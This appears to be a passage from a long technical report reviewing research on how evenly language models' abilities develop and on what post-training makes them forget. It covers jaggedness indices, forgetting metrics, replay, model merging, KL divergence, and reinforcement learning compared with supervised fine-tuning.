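Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person, or the average expert if the tester prefers that baseline. To stop one extreme result from dominating, they suggest cutting off z at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J:

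J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. A model has a J of 0 if its z-score, its distance above or below people, is the same on every task. The trend is each version's J minus the previous version's, and a positive result means the newer version is more jagged.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Gemini models and two tests. On the 2025 AIME, people average 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8.

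| Model | AIME score | AIME z | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks and less jagged, because its weaker ability improved more. Morris and colleagues use the two-task example only to explain the method and leave proper measurement to future research.

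The tests also limit what J can measure. The maximum score on the AIME is 15, so z cannot exceed 2.50 there, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives 1.57. Any model that gets perfect scores on both tests will have a J of about 0.47, however far its mathematical ability exceeds what the exam tests. The cut-off has a similar effect, since an ability 3 standard deviations above the human average counts the same as one 30 above it. As models reach the maximum score on more tests, J will tend to fall whether or not their abilities are becoming more even.

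The index also depends on the choice of tasks, since a model could become smoother on one set and more jagged on another. Morris and colleagues describe three possible bases for choosing them: abilities from the study of human cognition, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the work people use models for. They also suggest calculating the index at different stages of development, because supervised fine-tuning and RLVR may increase jaggedness by pushing a model towards specific goals. A developer that did this with a broad, unsaturated set of tests could see which stage makes its models more jagged.

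### A profile based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the first approach. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test draws on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential account of how human mental abilities are organised, and scores ten broad abilities out of 10 each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

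| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten ability scores rose and three stayed the same. The scores became slightly more uneven, as their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1 and the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 8 points to 10. But the gains extended well beyond mathematics and included hearing and vision.

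The widest gap is between mathematics and storing new long-term memories, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. This fits the lack of learning from repeated play in Earthborne Rangers. But GPT-4 already had this weakness, so a shift towards reinforcement learning did not create it.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the scale would hide part of any later trend. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so further progress in these areas cannot raise its score. Most gains in other abilities would bring them closer to full marks and make the profile look smoother, even if mathematics were still improving fastest.

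## What post-training makes models forget

Researchers can measure the effect of a single stage of training by testing an open model, whose weights anyone can download, just before and just after that stage. These tests have found real losses, especially after training on narrow material. In most general-purpose models, though, post-training fixed more wrong answers than it introduced, and some of the apparent losses came from models giving correct answers in the wrong format.

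### Counting answers instead of averaging scores

If a model forgets one US president and learns another, its average score stays the same, but it now answers questions about the first president incorrectly. For this reason, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tracks each question separately. It defines forgetting as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. It counts changes from wrong to right as backward transfer, although many of these gains are in subjects the training covered.

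Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) presented full results in a later version, under the same title, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. One of the models they tested was Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared its base version with its instruction-tuned version, which post-training had turned into an assistant. On questions about history, law, philosophy and similar subjects, the share the model got right, after a correction for guessing, rose only from 78.6% to 78.9%. But this average hides larger changes in individual answers. The instruction-tuned version got 5.3% of the questions wrong that the base version had got right, and 5.6% right that the base version had got wrong, so about one answer in nine changed.

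### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the questions are multiple choice, so a model can lose a correct answer that it never knew. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the *k* options. If its accuracy is *a*, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a) / (k − 1). With four options and 80% accuracy, that is 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%. They then estimate how many answers go from right to wrong by chance:

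F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gains no new correct answers. Raw forgetting is 10%. The formula subtracts 0.20 / 3 × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves corrected forgetting of 8%. Both versions of the paper give "about 6%", but that doesn't follow from the formula. Any new correct answers would raise the figure above 8%. If the model had gained 5% of the questions, it must have lost 15% for accuracy to fall by 10 points, and corrected forgetting would be 13%.

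The correction probably removes too little. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate after training, but the questions a model guesses on are harder for it than average. If it still doesn't know the answer and guesses again, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose training changes nothing and accuracy stays at 80%. The model is guessing on 26.7% of the questions, and 5% of all questions will go from right to wrong by luck. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so 3.7% of the questions would still be counted as forgotten.

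Real models seem to guess less randomly than this. Further reinforcement learning apparently barely changed Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, which lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues also found much the same pattern when they counted only questions that a model got right in both of two separate runs, or wrong in both. A loss of 15% is therefore not mostly noise, though a loss of 2% or 3% may be.

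### Results by stage of training

The study covers nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Its text reports 12 benchmarks, though the appendix to the later version lists 18. Harmon and colleagues divided the benchmarks into almost 100 smaller tests and grouped these by subject. They ran each test at least three times and let most models write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

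Each cell below gives the percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained, both corrected for guessing. The mathematics column mostly covers multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Model | All subjects | Culture | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 / 5.1 | 8.8 / 5.6 | 3.8 / 12.4 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 7.8 / 3.4 |
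| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 / 6.3 | 17.8 / 6.9 | 9.8 / 9.9 | 9.8 / 11.9 | 7.5 / 4.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
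| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 / 15.4 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 11.7 / 10.8 | 4.8 / 28.9 | 3.3 / 35.0 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 / 6.2 | 7.5 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 11.3 | 2.8 / 5.7 | 3.2 / 9.4 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 / 5.3 | 7.6 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 3.8 | 1.0 / 6.2 | 1.0 / 10.1 |
| Code reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model | Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | 14.9 / 5.8 | 20.9 / 5.2 | 11.5 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 8.1 | 13.3 / 10.7 |

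Further pretraining on code or mathematics brought few gains in other subjects. Qwen2.5-Math lost the ability to answer 20.0% of the questions on history, law and similar subjects, and gained it for only 1.6%. It also scored lower than its general predecessor on mathematics problems that require a written answer, at 10.3% compared with 12.8%. The extra mathematics training is unlikely to have caused this drop, and a more likely cause is that the researchers limited this model to 4,096 tokens.

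QwQ and Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B offer the most useful comparison because they share a base model. Qwen2.5 Instruct is an ordinary assistant, while QwQ was trained in long reasoning. Compared with Qwen2.5 Instruct, QwQ lost slightly fewer answers overall and about as many in culture, and it gained far more in mathematics. On problems that require a written answer, it gained 54.8% of the questions and lost 1.1%. This suggests that training in reasoning is not especially destructive.

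Developers can also give reasoning training to a finished assistant. This changed few answers outside mathematics when they used little data, but the results varied widely when they used a lot. OpenThinker2 lost very little, while the models that Nvidia trained to reason about code lost two to three times as many answers as they gained. OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics, did worst, losing 28.8% and gaining 4.2%. Harmon and colleagues list it among the models trained from an assistant, but its starting scores are identical to those of the base version. If it did start from the base model, it may never have had general training in following instructions.

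Overall, models trained on one or two domains forgot more than models trained on a mixture. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they compared models that different teams had already released, so the training data, amount of training and starting model varied along with the method. Controlled experiments suggest that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

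### What the culture and knowledge scores measure

General-purpose models lose the most in the categories called culture and knowledge, but these losses may not reflect a loss of breadth. The culture score comes from just two tasks, judging sentences about sport and recommending films. The knowledge score combines two sets of general-knowledge questions with reading comprehension of simple stories and an object-counting exercise, so it could fall because a model miscounts.

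Broader collections of academic questions better show what happens to general knowledge. One group covers 19 subjects, from world religions to European history, and another covers science, medicine and technology. QwQ lost 3.1% of the questions in the first group and gained 6.3%, and in the second it lost 2.2% and gained 13.8%. So a model trained heavily in reasoning answered more questions correctly than before in both groups, even though it had forgotten some answers.

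The prompts also differed. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples to show the answer format, but gave post-trained models only instructions. A film recommendation has no strictly correct answer, so examples may help a model work out what kind of answer is expected, and removing them may explain part of the loss in culture. When both versions were assistants and neither saw examples, culture losses were often smaller, at 7.5% for s1.1 32B and 7.6% for OpenThinker2. On many of the academic questions, the prompts favoured the post-trained models, and some of their gains come from being allowed to reason before answering, while the base models had to answer at once.

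### Ability, default behaviour and reliability

A model can keep all its knowledge and still become less useful, for instance by leaving things out of its answers or losing track of a long conversation. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes by dividing a model's behaviour into three parts. "Can" covers what the model is able to do when well prompted, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages. "Will" covers what it does by default, including how much it writes and when it refuses. "How" covers how reliably it carries out a task, including whether it follows instructions, uses tools correctly and remembers earlier turns.

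The researchers, most of them at the information company Thomson Reuters, took seven finished assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical material mixed with general data. They then measured how each model's scores had changed on 28 existing benchmarks. For supervised fine-tuning they used 60,000 example answers, half of them from the specialist field. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, using the original model as a fixed reference.

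When Thede and colleagues compared fine-tuning with DPO, using the same amount and mix of data and the same training settings, scores fell by an average of 12.7% with fine-tuning and 2.7% with DPO. They think DPO's reference model limits how much the trained model changes. In a smaller test with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scores fell by a similar average amount to DPO, but some models became less reliable at carrying out tasks.

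The families reacted very differently. These are the changes after fine-tuning on legal material:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the relevant points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

The abilities that declined after training differed between models. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad test of academic knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the two familiar benchmarks would have missed the decline. Llama's performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed. On knowledge and basic skills, Gemma fell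 by 11.3% and Llama by 4.3%, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and code, while Qwen stayed stable.

Losses in multilingual ability, mathematics and memory for earlier turns are clearly harmful, but some other changes are harder to judge. Thede and colleagues count shorter answers as forgetting, though a lawyer may prefer them. Gemma also became 54.9% less willing to attempt tasks with missing information, and refusing may sometimes be the right response. Averages that include changes like these overstate how much ability the models lost. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they say that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the use.

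### Replaying general data

One way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes general tasks into the specialist training so that the model keeps practising them. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, using RLVR on models that handle images as well as text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on about 70,000 reasoning problems, many of them mathematical, with or without two general tasks, which were finding an object from a description and reading text in pictures.

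| Test | Original model | Reasoning only | Even replay | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding described objects (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| Questions from blind people about their photos (VizWiz) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone made the model clearly worse at finding objects but did not weaken its perception overall. Its scores fell by 7.5 points on finding objects and about 1 point on reading text. They rose on the other seven of the nine tests, including by nearly 12 points on photographs taken by blind people.

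Replaying the general data in equal shares brought that skill back to its original level. It also reduced the gain in mathematics, presumably because the model spent less of its training on reasoning. RECAP, the method that Phan and colleagues propose, is meant to avoid this cost by changing how much each training objective counts as training proceeds. For each objective *k*, it compares the average loss (the training error) over the last ten steps with the average over the ten steps before:

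c_k = earlier average / latest average

The paper's main text prints this ratio the other way up, but its code uses this form. A value above 1 means that the model is improving. RECAP then adds a measure of instability, i_k, which is larger when the loss fluctuates more. With K objectives, the weight of each is

λ_k = K e^(s_k / 5) / Σ e^(s_j / 5), where s_k = c_k + i_k.

For example, once the model has learned to put its answers in the required format, the reward for doing so is steady, and weight shifts from it to accuracy on reasoning problems, which still fluctuates.

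RECAP scored higher than evenly weighted replay on all nine tests and matched reasoning-only training in mathematics. The size of the advantage is surprising because the instability measure seems to change the weights only slightly. Later in training, it was about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and close to zero for format. If both objectives were otherwise equal, accuracy would get only 6% more weight, since e^(0.3 / 5) is about 1.06. The benchmark results are reported without margins of error, so some of the advantage could be chance.

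The recovery at finding objects is easier to explain. The replayed data came from a collection of more than 321,000 examples of almost the same task, so the model was practising the skill that the test measured. Replay is therefore useful if a developer knows which skills are at risk, but this result doesn't show that it protects abilities left out of the replayed data. The result for reading text is discouraging, because the score was slightly lower with replay than without it, even though the replayed data included practice at that skill.

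The abstract of *Beyond Reasoning Gains* also reports that open reasoning models lose faithfulness, meaning their answers stick less closely to the evidence, but the paper's experiments do not measure this. Phan and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that reasoning models make more things up, so replay has not been shown to fix that problem.

Thede and colleagues got less encouraging results from general data. When they replaced their legal mixture with an equally large sample from Tülu 3, a general collection of post-training data, forgetting did not consistently fall. Models coped better with rephrased questions but became slightly worse at mathematics and reasoning. This need not contradict the other findings, because the legal mixture was already half general, and a broad collection of example answers can still teach a style that differs from the original model's. Phan and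 colleagues instead replayed tasks that closely matched the skill they wanted to keep.

Another possible remedy is merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after training. Harmon and colleagues found that it worked only when training had changed the weights slightly. Merging slightly improved the first OpenThinker model, whose weights had moved by 1.8% of their original size. With OpenThinker3, where the figure was about 20%, the merged model often repeated words without answering. Thede and colleagues could reduce forgetting by merging, but only by giving up some of the new legal skill.

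### Lost knowledge or lost access

A wrong answer after training may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that the same question no longer brings it out. Harmon and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate the two. In their own checks, coding models questioned without worked examples seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might respond and then add program code, with the answer somewhere inside. Adding a few examples of the expected format removed much of this apparent forgetting. The examples were there to teach the format and not the answers, so the models must still have had that knowledge.

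Nvidia's code-reasoning models had a similar problem. When the answer options were numbers, the models sometimes gave the number instead of its letter, and the scoring software marked this as wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore had another language model read the answers. This reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall pattern unchanged, so formatting explains only some of the forgetting.

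Phan and colleagues' results include an even clearer case. Vision-R1, a released reasoning model, scored 0.00 on a multiple-choice test about diagrams, while the original Qwen model scored 67.6. A model that knew nothing would still get some answers right by guessing, so the zero almost certainly means that the scoring software could not recognise Vision-R1's answers.

Gains can be misleading for the same reason. The smaller Qwen model scored 6.2% on a multiple-choice science test before training, far below chance, and 64.9% after training with even replay. Much of that improvement must have come from learning to present answers properly.

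Other evidence suggests that lost behaviour can be recovered. Llama's ability to follow instructions fell by 13.5% after legal fine-tuning, but the loss shrank to 1.7% after Thede and colleagues applied DPO, a form of preference training. Coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. DPO may have taught these behaviours again, so the recovery doesn't prove that they survived the legal fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Suhas Kotha and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning changes how a model identifies its task and does not erase its abilities.

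A relearning experiment would better show whether facts are lost or only inaccessible. Researchers could briefly retrain a model on half of the facts it seems to have forgotten, then test it on the other half. If it could now recall those facts, and a control model that had never known them could not after the same retraining, the knowledge must still have been in the model. The difference matters little to a user who gets a wrong answer, but a developer can often restore access with a better prompt or a little more training, whereas lost facts have to be taught again.

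### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all these models are far smaller than a frontier model, and it's unclear how much size affects forgetting. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 3.9% with 32 billion. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it fell from 8.5% with 3 billion to 6.7% with 32 billion, although losses in culture did not shrink. If forgetting kept falling with size, a frontier model would forget little. But Thede and colleagues, whose largest model has 80 billion parameters, found no consistent effect of size.

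The training in these studies also differs from that of frontier developers. Thede and colleagues added a single specialist stage to other companies' finished assistants. A law firm or hospital might do the same, but their results are weaker evidence about a developer that plans every stage together and can check for losses along the way. Phan and colleagues normally switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes forgetting easier. Their main training run also lasted only 500 steps with 64 answers each, or 32,000 answers in total. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, and a small effect could grow over a longer run. Harmon and colleagues found that once there was a lot of data, the amount no longer reliably predicted forgetting, but none of their models comes close to the scale of frontier models in 2026.

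QwQ is probably the best available stand-in for a frontier model, since it is a complete reasoning model that its developer released for general use. Its results give little reason to expect a frontier model to lose much academic knowledge, but these tests do not cover prose or humour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could count the same changes in their own models after each stage of training, but outsiders cannot because these companies do not release the base versions of their leading models.

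## Whether reinforcement learning preserves and transfers skills

Harmon and colleagues could not separate the effect of the training method from the effects of differences in data and starting model. In experiments that keep the data and starting model the same, reinforcement learning usually damages other skills less than supervised fine-tuning does, and sometimes improves them. This is a problem for the claim that models are narrowing, because people who make that claim blame the reinforcement learning stage of training.

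### Measuring how far training moves a model

A language model gives every possible answer to a question some probability, and training changes these probabilities. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the change. If the original model gives an answer y with probability p(y), and the trained model gives it with probability q(y), then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when the trained model favours answers that the original rarely gave.

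Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second and fourth are correct. Training could make the model always right by removing the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportion of 3 to 1, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the original model would then be 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.92. Training could instead teach the model to give only the fourth answer, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both trained models would get full marks, but the second would be much further from the original.

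Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own answers. In 100 attempts, the original model would give the second answer about 30 times and the fourth about 10 times, so rewards for correct answers strengthen both in roughly that proportion. In supervised fine-tuning, the result depends on the examples. If they always give the fourth answer, the model learns to give only that one, even though it already gave the second, also correct, more often.

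### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference explains forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. For each task, they trained many models with each method, using a range of settings, and compared those that did equally well on that task. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

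They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on these older skills hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with large losses on the older ones. In mathematics, even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the old scores. Fine-tuning on the chemistry questions led to much the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

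Training language models hundreds of times would have been expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller neural network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to identify whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could label an image correctly in many ways. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

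Forgetting followed the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new digit task. One curve fitted both training methods and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71. A developer could use such a curve to estimate forgetting from the new task alone.

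The curve uses KL(p‖q), which weights each answer by how often the original model gave it, while the worked example uses KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) would be infinite in the example because the trained models never give some answers that the original did. If each trained model instead left 1% of the probability on its remaining answers, in their original proportions, KL(p‖q) would be 2.09 for keeping both correct answers and 3.82 for keeping only the fourth. This is the same ranking as under KL(q‖p). In the digit experiment, KL(q‖p) predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(p‖q), with an R² of 0.93.

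Two further tests suggest that how far training moves a model from its original answers matters more than the training method. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions, to check whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from penalising wrong answers. A version that only rewarded right answers worked about as well as the full method, provided the model being trained had just produced those answers. A method that penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

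They also prove that, under idealised conditions, training with pass-or-fail rewards leads to whichever always-correct model has the smallest KL(q‖p). Neural networks do not strictly meet those conditions. Nobody has explained why a large shift on one task should damage performance on another.

### On-policy data without a simple law

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about training methods with different models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After each run, they tested the model on the tasks it had not trained on, mathematics problems and two safety tests. In the fine-tuning runs, the models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model.

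Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Trained task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Academic knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
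| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Academic knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than fine-tuned models in all six comparisons, though fine-tuning taught instruction following better. In ordinary conversation, an AI judge preferred the original Llama model's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. After training on Countdown, that figure was 42.0% with reinforcement learning and 0.0% with fine-tuning. The fall to zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped answering in a usable form, rather than lost all its conversational knowledge.

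These reinforcement learning runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but forgetting stayed about the same when Chen and colleagues removed it, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they conclude that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning can gain much of the same advantage. When they had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, it forgot little or nothing.

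The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues compared on this point, the correlation was only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. Pooling the tasks may have weakened it, since divergences were far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, but the relationship often failed within single tasks too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each of the three tasks, once on a larger model's answers and once on answers the small model had given before training. In four of these six pairs, the version that diverged more from the original model forgot less. Reinforcement learning always produced both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, so divergence distinguishes it well from fine-tuning but is a poor predictor of which of two fine-tuned models will forget more.

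The theory also doesn't easily explain the effects of fine-tuning a model on its own original answers. Keeping only the correct answers gives exactly the proportions with the smallest KL(q‖p), like the 0.75 and 0.25 in the worked example. Yet a small Llama model trained this way on academic knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, possibly because repeated training on a fixed, fairly small set of answers pushed it well past those proportions. Fresh answers would correct for this, because they reflect what the model has already learned.

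### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether training on mathematics preserves a model's existing skills and whether it improves them. The researchers trained two copies of the Qwen3 14B base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's correct worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the right answer. They tested both copies on three groups of four benchmarks.

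| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| – Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| – Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| – Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Non-reasoning, average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| – Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
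| – Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| – Spotting invented information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The paper gives the reinforcement learning average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0. Even with that correction, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved coding by 11 points and science by 15, and left instruction following intact. Fine-tuning on the same problems also improved science and planning, but damaged coding and most non-reasoning skills.

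Most of the average gain outside reasoning comes from CoQA, on which the base model scored only 10%. Without CoQA, the average rises by only 4 points, from 57.5 to 61.6. The base model may have scored so low because it answered in the wrong format, and the same problem probably exaggerates the damage from fine-tuning. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right, and a score of 2.3% must mostly reflect wrongly formatted answers.

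The researchers' analysis of individual words shows how this can happen. They asked both trained models to write a resignation email and counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The output of the model trained by reinforcement learning had 14 such tokens, while the fine-tuned model's had 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The fine-tuned model had learned from its teacher a way of working suited to long mathematical arguments, and it applied this to the email, where it didn't help.

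The ICML version attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, whether the model learns from rewards or from supervision. This agrees with the research on forgetting. But neither trained copy was compared with a copy trained on varied material using the same amount of computing power. The experiment therefore shows that mathematics training can have broad benefits, but not whether broader training would have had more.

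Skills also seem to transfer better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way round. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts used in reinforcement learning and the source of the reward. Small models trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model scoring their answers, gained almost as much in mathematics and code as models trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. To improve at open-ended tasks, though, the models needed a reward model, and they improved more when the prompts were more open-ended. With only an automatic checker, progress on these tasks levelled off whatever the prompts were. A developer that relied heavily on checkable rewards could therefore get uneven progress across skills without any of them declining.

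### Training on several subjects in turn

Commercial models train on many subjects, and training on a later subject can undo what they learned from an earlier one. The chipmaker Nvidia has published unusually detailed results on this in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers trained open Qwen3 base models with supervised fine-tuning and then five stages of reinforcement learning, and tested them after every stage. The scores below are for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

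| Test | After fine-tuning | Human preferences | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding contests | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
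| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

Wang and colleagues found that the largest gain in programming came from training on human preferences, even though they had removed all mathematics and competitive programming questions from that stage. It raised the score by 10.6 points, while the stage devoted to coding contests added 2.9. They think the model learned to be less wordy and repetitive, so it more often finished its reasoning within the length limit. If so, the model did improve, but not quite in its programming skill.

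The same stage caused the worst interference, cutting the score for following exact instructions by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues partly blame a conflict between rewards, since an answer that people like may break a strict rule about length or format. The next stage had the opposite problem. An automatic checker gives full marks to a badly written summary if it stays under a 300-word limit, so early attempts made the chat answers worse. The researchers therefore gave no reward to answers that broke the instructions and between 1 and 2 points to those that followed them, depending on how the reward model rated their quality. This limited the loss in chat quality to 3.6 points while the instruction score rose by 37.8.

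Later training in mathematics and code did little harm to either skill. By the end, the model scored higher on every test in the table than it had after fine-tuning, though its chat quality never fully returned to its peak.

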